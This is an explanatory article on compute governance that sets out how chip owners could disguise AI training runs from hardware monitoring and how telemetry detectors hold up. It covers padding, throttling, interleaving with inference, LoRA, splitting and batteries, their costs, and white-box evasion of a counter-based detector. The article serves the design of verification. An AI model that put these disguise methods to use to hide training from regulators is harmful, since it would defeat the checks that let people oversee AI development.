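# How chip owners could disguise AI training from hardware monitoring, and which measurements hold up

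## What compute rules ask and what the hardware shows

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the chips that run it. Building a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors working for months, and outsiders can count, meter and visit processors, which they can't do with ideas or code. Several laws therefore impose duties based on the amount of computation that goes into a model, and researchers have sketched international agreements that would cap it. Enforcing either kind of rule requires finding out what a given set of chips is doing, which the people running them may want to hide. They can slow a job down, mix it with other jobs or break it into pieces so that it looks like a different kind of job when measured.

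The two activities that matter most are training, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by learning from data, and inference, which runs a finished model to get answers. The owner (also called the "operator" or "prover" in papers) controls the chips and their software and has to obey the rules. The verifier is the outside party that checks that the owner complies.

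### The thresholds in force

Legislators set training thresholds in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, roughly one multiplication or addition. In the European Union, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the AI Act as amended to July 27, 2026, still lists that figure, although the article provides for the Commission to adjust it as technology changes. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all.

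California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and includes the same later training. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The federal Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

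These numbers translate into hardware through a formula in the guidelines of the European Commission (2025):

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak the work achieves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reaching 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days, with U at 34%. That chip count looks too high. At the peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second that the Commission uses for the H100, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. The European threshold is a tenth as high, at 10^25 FLOP, and would take fewer than 4,000 chips over the same 90 days.

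Developers can legally cross any of these thresholds, but doing so triggers duties such as publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents or notifying the Commission. Developers count their own compute, and the Commission lets them estimate it by any method, provided they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027 and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify them.

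### Kind and amount

A verifier checking a training threshold has to establish that the chips were training, and how much. Heim and colleagues call these tasks workload classification and compute accounting. The verifier needs both. A company with 100,000 H100s serving a popular chatbot performs 10^26 operations in about five weeks, at the utilization assumed above, without training anything. Knowing only that a cluster is training does not distinguish an afternoon's fine-tuning from a frontier run.

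No single job can use more compute than the person running it has available in total. If that total is below the threshold, the verifier doesn't need to classify any workloads, so classification matters only for large holdings. This assumes the total includes compute held under other accounts or with other providers, since a run could be split across them.

The same goes for a rule that permits inference and restricts training. No law now in force in the EU, California or New York works that way, but proposals for international agreements do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how a government could show that its known data centres are not carrying out a large training run. The data centre's owner records what its chips did in a register, and these entries are the declared work. The verifier confirms as much of the register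 as possible, and the government has shown compliance when too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Classification reduces the number of unexplained chip-hours, and accounting determines whether the number left is small enough.

The legal meaning of training does not match the physical one. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has a model write 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts towards the new model. But producing those samples is inference, and it looks like inference on the hardware. The same is true of much of reinforcement learning, which the American laws include, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts and only part of it learning from them. The Commission also excludes calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory, even though these look the same as the original calculations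 on a power meter. So a regulator with a perfect detector of weight changes still could not work out the legal total. The verifier would also need to know what the generated text was for, and the only ready source of that information is the owner's declaration.

### One training step, and inference beside it

A large training run repeats one step many thousands of times. Usually, many copies of the model work in parallel, each running on one or more chips and processing its own slice of the data.

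In the forward pass, every copy runs its slice through the model layer by layer and produces predictions. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with P weights needs about 2P FLOP per token. The chips keep every layer's intermediate results for the next phase.

The backward pass works through the layers in reverse, calculating a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Each layer needs two calculations the size of its forward pass, one for the gradients of its own weights and one for the signal passed back to the previous layer, so the backward pass takes 4P FLOP per token. Adding the forward pass's 2P gives the approximation in the Commission's guidelines, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model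 of 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, or 2P per token.

Next the copies exchange gradients and average them. Each copy has processed different data, so without averaging they would become different models. For a model of 70 billion weights, with two bytes per gradient, each copy contributes 140 gigabytes per step. Engineers usually start sending the later layers' gradients while the chips are still computing those of the earlier layers, which reduces the time the chips spend waiting.

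The optimizer update comes last. The chips shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Most training methods also keep one or two running averages per weight, which the chips read and rewrite too. The update takes only a handful of operations per weight for the whole step, whereas the forward and backward passes take six per weight for each token, and a step may include millions of tokens. But the update moves a lot of data in and out of memory, and the chips' arithmetic units are mostly idle while this happens.

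Inference has two phases. In the first, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together, which keeps the arithmetic units as busy as a training forward pass does. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, along with a growing cache of data about the prompt and the answer so far. When the chip serves many users at once, they share each fetch of the weights, but memory speed usually still limits how fast it can generate tokens.

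| Phase | Power of the chip | Memory | Traffic between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: forward pass | High and steady | Fills with intermediate results | Only among chips that share one copy of the model |
| Training: backward pass | High and steady, for about twice as long | Intermediate results drain away, gradients take their place | As in the forward pass, often with gradients already on their way |
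| Training: gradient exchange | A sharp swing | Little change | A heavy burst among all copies |
| Training: optimizer update | A brief dip | One sweep through weights, gradients and running averages | Little, though some systems redistribute the new weights |
| Inference: reading the prompt | High while the prompt lasts | The cache fills | Only among chips that share one copy |
| Inference: generating tokens | Usually lower, varying with demand | Constant reading of weights and cache | Small, frequent messages among chips that share one copy |

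Much of training resembles inference. The forward pass is nearly the same work as reading a prompt, and the backward pass is more of the same kind of multiplication. Even low power during the update doesn't by itself prove that a chip is training, since token generation is also memory-bound and also tends to draw less power. That leaves the shape of the update's power draw and its place in the training cycle to distinguish training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the supply current of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran seventeen language models and found that the update, more than anything else, made training stand out.

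Training leaves a different mark across many chips. Training copies cannot start the next step until they finish exchanging data, so they all compute together and pause together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the resulting power draw for a whole facility, which is high and nearly constant during computing, has a brief, large spike as the links between machines saturate, then falls before the next round. A dip might seem more likely while chips wait for data, and the direction of the swing probably depends on how much of the exchange the software overlaps with computing, but the pattern is regular either way. Large runs repeat it at a fairly fixed rate, called the iteration cadence, which is often about once a second. Separate copies of a model serving users do not need to run in step.

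### Where to measure, and who controls the instrument

The nearest readings come from the chip itself. Nvidia's chips report power, temperature, utilization, memory use, clock speeds and bus traffic through the company's management library, NVML, which refreshes these counters tens of times a second. The counters already exist on every such chip. As Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), they expose neither model weights nor training data, which makes them easier for a company to accept. Their weakness is that the owner's software reads them and passes them on.

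A probe on the supply cable bypasses that software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current-sensing coil around the power conductors of their H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. The probe measures only current, while the counters report several quantities, but it samples far faster and the verifier can own it. However, someone has to enter the building to install it, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably have to monitor it on site continuously.

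Beyond the card, power can be metered for a rack, a row or the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) stresses that a counter reports one card from the card's own sensors, whereas a facility meter measures the sum of many cards through all the equipment that feeds them. In that sum, the power swings of unrelated jobs blur together, while those of chips working in step add up. A grid company may own the meter at the site boundary, but the chip owner decides what stands between it and the chips, which could include batteries that smooth the load. The paper proposes metering the batteries too, because they would have to charge and discharge at the training cadence to flatten the load. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier has to measure closer to the chips.

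The size of a site's power load is weak evidence of AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, estimates that 1,000 H100s draw about one megawatt, so the 38,000-chip run worked out above would draw about 38 megawatts. The survey cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is most likely an undercount. A hundred H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, and at that scale nothing about the power supply would distinguish the site to an outside observer.

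The remaining place to monitor is the network links. A tap on the site's outside connection would catch little, because a training run needs only occasional outside traffic and the owner can cut even that. The gradients travel on the links between the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that both sides vet a device that intercepts this internal traffic and checks it against the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to evade both the on-chip and off-chip methods until much more research is done.

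### Who evades, and by what means

Much of the early work considered cloud customers, who rent chips and control only the software running on them. The provider owns the machines, writes the bills and reads the sensors. Heim and colleagues reviewed the data providers collect and judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data (which chips, for how many hours). Customers could change their workloads to alter power, utilization or network readings, though this would probably reduce performance somewhat.

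Classification works fairly well when customers don't disguise their workloads. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten model architectures with 95% accuracy on a university cluster. They add that a 5% error rate may still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Evaluating a detector therefore requires both its detection rate (the share of training it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of permitted work it wrongly flags).

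Owners with their own data centres, including some leading AI companies, are a harder case because no independent provider handles the readings. The owner can replace drivers, alter the host computer, rewire the power supply and choose what to send the verifier. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes this level of control. It argues that current chips offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a capable adversary can modify or virtualize the chip, so a verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host.

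This gives the owner a choice that the customer lacks, between forging the measurements and shaping the workload. To forge a measurement, the owner's software invents a value or replays a recording of permitted work while something else runs. A better classifier doesn't help, because the false data can be a perfect copy of honest data, so the verifier needs readings that the owner cannot tamper with. To shape the workload, the owner pads, throttles, interleaves or splits the training until an accurate measurement of it resembles inference. A cable probe that belongs to the verifier exposes a forged counter, because forging doesn't change the current in the cable. The probe doesn't protect against shaping in the same way, because shaping does change the current, and the verifier has to find whatever trace of training is left in it.

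## The ways to reshape a workload and what they cost

An owner who reshapes a workload still has to do the training, so each method changes some measurements but not others. Some methods slow the training down, some reduce how much the model learns from each operation, and some mainly require more equipment.

### Seven families

Padding adds idle time between training steps or fills the gaps with useless work. It changes average power and utilization and breaks up the regular timing of the steps, but every step still contains a full backward pass and optimizer update. Both kinds of padding slow training and waste chip time, but idling wastes much less electricity than useless work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports 63 to 96 watts for an idle Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports about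 370 watts for training on a single A100.

Throttling lowers the chip's clock speed or caps its power. This reduces peak power and makes each training step take longer, but the phases of the step stay in the same order. Supply voltage normally falls along with clock speed, and the energy used per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so a throttled chip can use less energy per operation. But the work takes longer, so the chip's fixed power draw uses more energy.

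An owner can interleave training steps with other work, either by alternating the two on the chip or by running them side by side, with training using whatever capacity the other job leaves. Averages over a recording then mostly reflect the other job. The optimizer updates still leave their own trace, but in a smaller part of the recording. Training slows down because it shares the chip, and whether that is a real loss to the owner depends on how valuable the other work is.

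An owner can also make training imitate another specific workload. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* includes training disguised as scientific calculations and as cryptocurrency mining. Imitation changes the level and rhythm of power and utilization, but it cannot remove the backward pass or its extra arithmetic. The main drawback is slower training, since the owner has to hold the chip to a pattern that doesn't suit the training.

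Some disguises also increase power use outside the chip. The same study metered a desktop computer at the wall socket and found that one disguise that disrupted timing, and several that presented training as inference, kept the CPU busy. With these disguises, the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the graphics chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for undisguised work.

Switching to a lighter training method shrinks the optimizer update itself. The usual choice is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and uses

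W + B × A

in place of W. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, the owner trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. The update, the running averages in memory and the gradients that copies exchange all shrink by a similar proportion. The forward pass stays the same, as does the part of the backward pass that carries the error signal from layer to layer. Most of the other part, which calculates gradients for the frozen weights, disappears, so LoRA is usually faster than full fine-tuning. What the owner gives up is freedom in what the model can learn. LoRA also starts from a finished model, which makes it a poor substitute for training a frontier model from scratch.

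Splitting divides a run among chips, jobs, accounts, providers or sites. Each part has fewer chips, draws less power and performs fewer FLOP, but its chips still do ordinary training. The run needs more compute in total, because copies of the model joined by slow links exchange results less often, so each operation contributes less to training. The owner also needs more hardware. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled runs across sites no more powerful than 16 H100s each, joined by 100-megabit internet connections. In the model, a run of 10^25 FLOP used $31 million of hardware and cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. The estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the compute, is $3.8 billion, more than 120 times as much money.

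Batteries outside the chip can flatten the load on a grid-side meter without changing or slowing the training, but they don't affect chip counters, the current in the chip's supply cable or network traffic. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* lists the expenses: power electronics large enough for the full swing in power, batteries that wear out from charging and discharging at every training step, and energy lost in each cycle. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid, so finding it on site is weak evidence of concealment.

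### Putting the costs on one scale

Papers report lost speed in two ways. Gargiulo and Kulp use a throughput penalty p, the fraction of training tokens per second that a disguise costs. The owner then needs 1/(1 − p) times as much chip-time for the same training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* instead gives c, the extra time per token, which multiplies chip-time by 1 + c. The two figures describe the same loss when

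c = p / (1 − p)

A 50% penalty is therefore the same as 100% more time per token, so the raw percentages can't be compared directly. In that paper's tests, random idle time hid a noticeable share of training only when it added at least 159% to the time per token. An increase of 159% is a penalty of 61%, which is within the 28% to 69% range for Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises on one H200.

Lost learning needs a separate figure, because a run can process tokens at full speed and still waste them. Making the training steps irregular, for example, cost no speed in small-scale tests, but the model needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. If Δ is this learning cost, the owner needs 1 + Δ times as much compute. Rahman expresses the same kind of loss as an efficiency, so the reader has to divide by it. The efficiency of 0.37 for the split run of 10^25 FLOP means about 2.7 times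 as much compute. A disguise that loses both speed and learning multiplies chip-time by

(1 + Δ) / (1 − p)

With a 30% penalty and a 50% learning cost, this comes to 2.1. A measurement of speed alone would have given 1.4.

The two losses also have different legal effects. A training run of 10^26 FLOP still counts as 10^26 FLOP when padded with idle time. Lost learning means the owner must use more FLOP or accept a worse model. An owner who wants to stay under a legal FLOP threshold would therefore rather lose speed than learning.

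Equipment costs don't fit the formula because a battery's price depends on the size of the power swing, not the number of tokens. But lost speed becomes an equipment cost when the owner adds chips to make up for it.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, and the run has to finish in 100 days. Each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the owner needs about 29,000 chips. The earlier estimate of 38,000 assumed a shorter run and lower utilization. The penalties below are illustrative. The last column uses Rahman's prices of $25,000 for an H100 alone and about $50,000 including the server and the rest of the cluster.

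| Throughput penalty | Chip-time multiplied by | Chips needed for 100 days | Days needed with 29,000 chips | Hardware for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29,000 | 100 | $1.5 billion |
| 30% | 1.4 | 41,000 | 143 | $2.1 billion |
| 70% | 3.3 | 96,000 | 333 | $4.9 billion |
| 90% | 10 | 289,000 | 1,000 | $14.6 billion |

The number of chips needed rises slowly at first and then steeply as the penalty grows. Raising the penalty from zero to 30% adds 12,000 chips, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 193,000. A detector that forces the owner from a mild disguise to a heavy one can therefore be useful even if it can't detect the heavy one.

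### Decoys and paying customers

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* concludes that the economics of dilution and idle padding "are unviable at frontier scale". The bottom row of the table supports this, since few organisations could spend an extra $13 billion to hide one run. But this conclusion assumes that the time not spent on training is worthless and that the owner is in a hurry.

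In the first example, a 70% penalty means that 96,000 chips spend 30% of their time training and 70% on other work, equivalent to about 67,500 chips working full-time. If the other work is decoy inference, whose answers nobody reads, the owner wastes all of that capacity. If customers pay for the answers, the owner would have needed about 67,500 chips to serve them anyway, so the hidden run adds only the 29,000 chips it would have needed undisguised. The throughput penalty is 70% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which situation the owner is in.

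The measured penalties mostly assume that the owner disguises training with decoy inference rather than inference for real customers. Gargiulo and Kulp mixed LoRA with decoy inference and recorded penalties of 34% to 69% on the four models they list. They explain that the penalty comes from the decoys, since LoRA alone trains faster than full fine-tuning. An owner with real customers could avoid most of the penalty.

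Companies already run training and inference on the same chips for ordinary commercial reasons. They buy enough chips for the busiest moments, so many sit partly idle the rest of the time. In *DeltaServe*, Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix had an average load of about 60% of capacity, a pattern that held across six months of records. Their system uses the spare capacity for LoRA fine-tuning. It met every response-time target on the company's recorded traffic, and it trained 39% faster than reserving a separate chip for fine-tuning, using no more hardware.

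The largest deployment used a different filler, inference that can wait. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran this inference in the idle capacity of 8,054 production chips. It raised utilization by 34.6%, which saved the equivalent of 2,170 chips, and lengthened the wait for the first word of an urgent answer by less than 5%. This is good evidence that work can share chips at scale with little slowdown to urgent requests, but it isn't evidence about training. An owner who uses spare capacity for hidden training also gives up whatever inference that can wait would have earned there.

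Hidden training has to use machine time that the declared work leaves free, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, so busy chips leave little room for it however good the disguise is. At a load of 60%, an owner would need about 72,000 chips serving customers to have the equivalent of 29,000 free for training. Only a very large AI company has that many chips, but frontier rules are meant for those companies.

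Memory is a second limit, because full training has to store gradients and running averages as well as the model. *Harvest* (2026) cites an inference-only cluster at a major cloud provider where chips used 43% of their memory on average, and a cluster for developing language models where half the chips used more than 75%.

Timing is probably the harder problem. Customer demand rises and falls within fractions of a second, and differently on each chip, whereas a large synchronous run moves at the pace of its slowest copy, so one busy chip could hold up thousands. Fine-tuning a small adapter avoids this because it needs few chips. There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can be disguised with little overhead, but still none for training a frontier model from scratch.

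Disguises that require few extra resources may also fail to hide training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a small model on one H200 using capacity left over from declared inference. A check against recordings of the declared work alone flagged every five-second window of the training.

### Owners who can wait

The second assumption, a deadline, comes from competition. A developer whose run takes too long will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman turns this into a limit on the length of a run, using a formula from the research group Epoch AI:

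T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, so a factor of 3 per year counts as the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1. Rahman puts the current yearly factors at 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which gives a limit of about four and a half months. With 29,000 chips, a 30% penalty makes the example run slightly longer than that, and a 70% penalty makes it last eleven months.

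An international agreement that slowed AI progress would raise this limit. Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending under such an agreement, which gives a limit of 740 days. Over that time, an undisguised run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 3,900 chips. With a 70% penalty it needs 13,000, less than half the number the undisguised run needed in 100 days. The strictest agreements, which depend most on detection, could therefore make slow disguises practical.

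Every additional month gives whistleblowers, inspectors and financial investigators more chances to find the run, as Rahman notes, so the owner also has a reason to finish sooner. The best length for a hidden run depends on how good these other ways of detecting it are.

Cost is even less of a deterrent to an owner with spare chips. Buying the 67,500 extra chips needed to offset a 70% penalty would cost about $3.4 billion. An owner who already has them and can't sell their time pays mainly for electricity, and the chips draw about 68 megawatts when all are busy. Scher and Thiergart design their verification methods against well-resourced states, which may have idle chips and don't need to profit from them. Rahman thinks the cost of a split run makes it unattractive to developers today, but that they might accept it if regulation blocked ordinary training runs.

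Using real customer work as cover also complicates the count of unexplained chip-hours that Scher and Thiergart propose. Padding leaves idle hours that an inspector can ask about, but interleaving training with customers' jobs produces genuine inference in nearly every hour, backed by logs and invoices. A verifier who marks an hour as explained because declared work ran during it would miss anything else that ran alongside. The verifier has to count the capacity the declared work needed, which is harder to establish than the hours it ran.

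## Chip counters against disguised training

The readings that Nvidia's chips already produce are the easiest evidence for a verifier to collect. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published in June 2026, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested how well these readings expose an owner who is trying to hide training. They built a detector from nine NVML counters, then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the detector to recognise them. The experiment assumes that the readings reach the verifier unaltered, so it covers shaping but not forgery.

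### The recordings

The nine counters are chip utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the bus that links a chip to its host computer. The researchers read them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200 data-centre chip. Each run used one to eight chips in a single machine. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total, an average of five minutes of chip time each.

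Training made up 867 of the runs, and 421 of those were disguised. The undisguised training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights spread over several chips. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models, and the remaining 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers also used their wall-socket meter to check the power counter. Across 13 undisguised workloads, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the wall, so the counter tracks real power well when nobody interferes with it.

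### From readings to a verdict

The software cuts each recording into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and computes 166 numbers, or features, from each window. A random forest then classifies the window. Each of its 400 decision trees runs a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and the forest combines their results into a probability that the chip is training.

The detector works in two stages. The first separates AI work from other work and uses all the features. The second separates training from inference, and the researchers excluded the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from its features. An owner therefore can't make training look like inference at this stage just by matching the average power of an inference server.

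Of the 166 features, 117 are summary statistics of the nine counters, such as the average, maximum and spread. Averages help separate AI from other work but are much less useful for separating training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari checked this by measuring how many operations the chip performed per byte fetched from memory in 286 non-training configurations on one H100 model. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training.

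Other features describe variation over time. One is the standard deviation divided by the average, which shows how unsteady a reading is regardless of its level. Another is autocorrelation, which compares a series of readings with a copy of itself shifted by k seconds:

r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

Here x_t is the reading at second t and m is the average. A value near 1 means readings k seconds apart rise and fall together, as they do when a pattern repeats every k seconds. The detector uses shifts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds for power, utilization and memory.

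One reading a second is too slow to follow individual training steps, because it can only resolve patterns that take at least two seconds to repeat, and steps usually take less time than that. Faster patterns either average out or show up as false, slower ones. The patterns the detector can resolve are more likely to come from slower events, such as saving the model or starting another pass through a small dataset.

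These slower rhythms may not matter much either. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second ones. A five-second window has only five readings, too few to calculate autocorrelation at shifts of five seconds or more, so levels and second-to-second variation probably account for most of the accuracy.

Rahman and Tajdari added the remaining features in response to particular disguises. The correlation between power and memory measures whether the two rise and fall together, which is harder to fake than either one alone. Cumulative energy is the sum of the power readings over time. Within a fixed 30-second window, this is 30 times the average power, so it adds information only if the sum covers a longer period. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training needs three times as much energy per token as inference, but the counters don't measure how many tokens the chip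 processes.

The last group of features describes how memory fills when a job starts. Full training needs more memory than inference, so these features measure how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. A verifier who starts recording in the middle of a run misses this evidence.

The table shows which readings each disguise mainly shifts. The third column gives the detection rate when the researchers trained the detector only on undisguised work. The last column gives the average rate when they trained it on other disguises but not the listed one (the "held-out strategy").

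| Disguise | Readings it mainly shifts | Undisguised examples only | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with idle time, in combination with other disguises | Average power and utilization, share of time idle | 19–100% | 97.6% |
| Throttling | Clock speed, power, temperature | 36% | 98.2% |
| Memory reduction | Memory in use and how it fills | 18% | 98.2% |
| Imitating scientific calculations or mining | Level and rhythm of power and utilization | 18–27% | 99.1% |
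| Keeping utilization low | Average utilization and power | 11% | 59.1% |
| Steering utilization with a feedback controller | Level and variation of utilization | 0% | 80.4% |
| Diluting training with inference | Nearly all averages, which then mostly reflect inference | 52–60% | 87.3% |

Padding, throttling, memory reduction and imitation could each defeat the first detector, but they did badly once it had examples of other disguises to learn from. One likely reason is that each disguise alters some readings but leaves the others nearly unchanged. A throttled chip, for instance, is busy all the time at a low clock speed, which is an unusual way to run a commercial inference service.

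Keeping utilization low worked better than any of these, although it is one of the simplest disguises, but the chip then does little training per hour. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how much each disguise slows training, so we can't compare that slowdown with their detection rates. The exception is padding, where the slowdown can be calculated from the idle time. The heaviest version left the chip idle 95% of the time, so a training run would need 20 times as much chip-time.

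### Five rounds

In each round, the researchers designed new disguises, tested them against the existing detector, and then retrained the detector on recordings of them. They grouped the disguises into 20 families, and the table below gives the range of detection rates within each round.

| Round | New disguises | Undisguised examples only | Previous round's detector | Retrained detector, held-out disguise |
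|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing utilization or disrupting timing | 6–96% | Same as column to the left | 59–100% |
| 2 | Memory reduction, throttling, interleaving, imitation | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Presenting training as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations, including padding | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Dividing or staggering disguised training among chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
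| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the round 4 detector | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The retrained detector caught every new run in every round when its training data included other runs of the same disguise. The held-out detection rate averaged 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% when the two families from round 5 are included.

The paper's best-known figure, 98.2% accuracy, comes from a different test, which covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs. The paper presents it as a result for undisguised work, but a test covering that many of the runs must have included disguised ones. The researchers did not split any run's windows between training and testing, but the training examples could still include other runs of the same disguise, so the figure mostly describes performance on familiar work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as the average for held-out strategies, but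 that average is 92.2%.

The detector worked well on new hardware. When the researchers trained it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the one left out, accuracy was at least 99.4%. Training on only one chip model was much less reliable, and accuracy often fell below 50% when they trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-centre chip. A verifier would need recordings from a range of chips, but perhaps not from every new product.

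### Knowing the detector

In round 5 the evader could examine the round 4 detector and design disguises around its weaknesses, which security researchers call a white-box attack. The most successful disguise evaded that detector 94% of the time. After retraining, the detector caught all the white-box disguises in its training data. In the held-out tests it caught 87.4% of full fine-tuning and 42.6% of LoRA diluted with inference, the lowest held-out rate in the study.

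These held-out rates apply to an owner whose information about the detector is one version out of date. The evader had studied the old detector, and the researchers then scored the same disguises with a new one. The evader had no chance to revise them against the new detector. For an owner who has the current version, the relevant range is 6% to 100%, depending on the disguise.

The paper calls white-box access "a disaster scenario for governance" and compares it to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. The LessWrong essay *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* objects that under a treaty, nobody would need to steal the detector. Rival states would each insist on inspecting a detector that could be used to accuse them of cheating, so both would have a copy. This seems right for treaties between rival states, but a cloud company that monitors its own customers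 could keep its detector private.

The essay suggests publishing the method while keeping the times and samples of each audit secret. Secrecy would prevent an owner from limiting good behavior to audits. It wouldn't help against a disguise that runs all the time, although the owner would then have to bear the disguise's overhead continuously.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that "defenders are structurally favored". Their best evidence is that retraining always worked and held-out rates were mostly high by round 4. A verifier would also need to recognise the disguise only once during the months that a real owner would have to keep it up.

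The third round, in which training was mixed into inference, fits this conclusion less well. After two rounds of retraining on low utilization, throttling and imitation, the detector caught 48% to 57% of the new disguises, no better than the 52% to 60% caught by a detector that had never seen a disguise. The rate rose to at least 87% only when the researchers added other disguises of the same general kind to the training data.

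The held-out tests are easier than they sound for the same reason. Holding out one family leaves similar ones among the training examples. When the researchers held out ordinary diluted training on several chips, for example, a staggered version stayed in the set. An owner who invents a disguise unlike anything in the verifier's collection is in the same position as the round 3 evader, so the fourth column of the table is a better guide to how well the verifier would detect a new disguise the first time it is used.

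The averages also depend on how the researchers grouped the disguises into families, because each family counts equally, whether or not a real owner would want to use it. An owner would choose the disguise that works best at an acceptable cost, so the weakest results matter more than the mean.

Retraining needs labelled examples, which the researchers had because they wrote the disguises. A real verifier would have to invent the disguise independently or learn of it from a whistleblower, an inspection or a captured program. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a method that needs no examples of disguises. It models only the power readings of known training runs and measures how far a new recording lies from them. With Llama models as the reference, training runs of Qwen models were close and inference was further away, while training of BERT, an older kind of language model,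 fell near the boundary. The method could help confirm that a declared training run is genuine. It is less useful against hidden training, because disguises are designed to move the recording away from the reference.

The verifier can also keep old recordings, an advantage that the rounds leave out. Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips, at four bytes per reading, come to about 311 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. If the verifier learns of a new disguise a year later, it can retrain the detector and run it on everything from that year. An owner who evades today's detector could therefore still be caught by a later one. This wouldn't prevent the training, but it might deter an owner who expects to be punished afterwards.

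### From eight chips to a frontier run

The paper's strongest results are for disguises on several chips, which is the most relevant case according to the paper because frontier training needs many chips. All four families had held-out detection rates of at least 99.6%.

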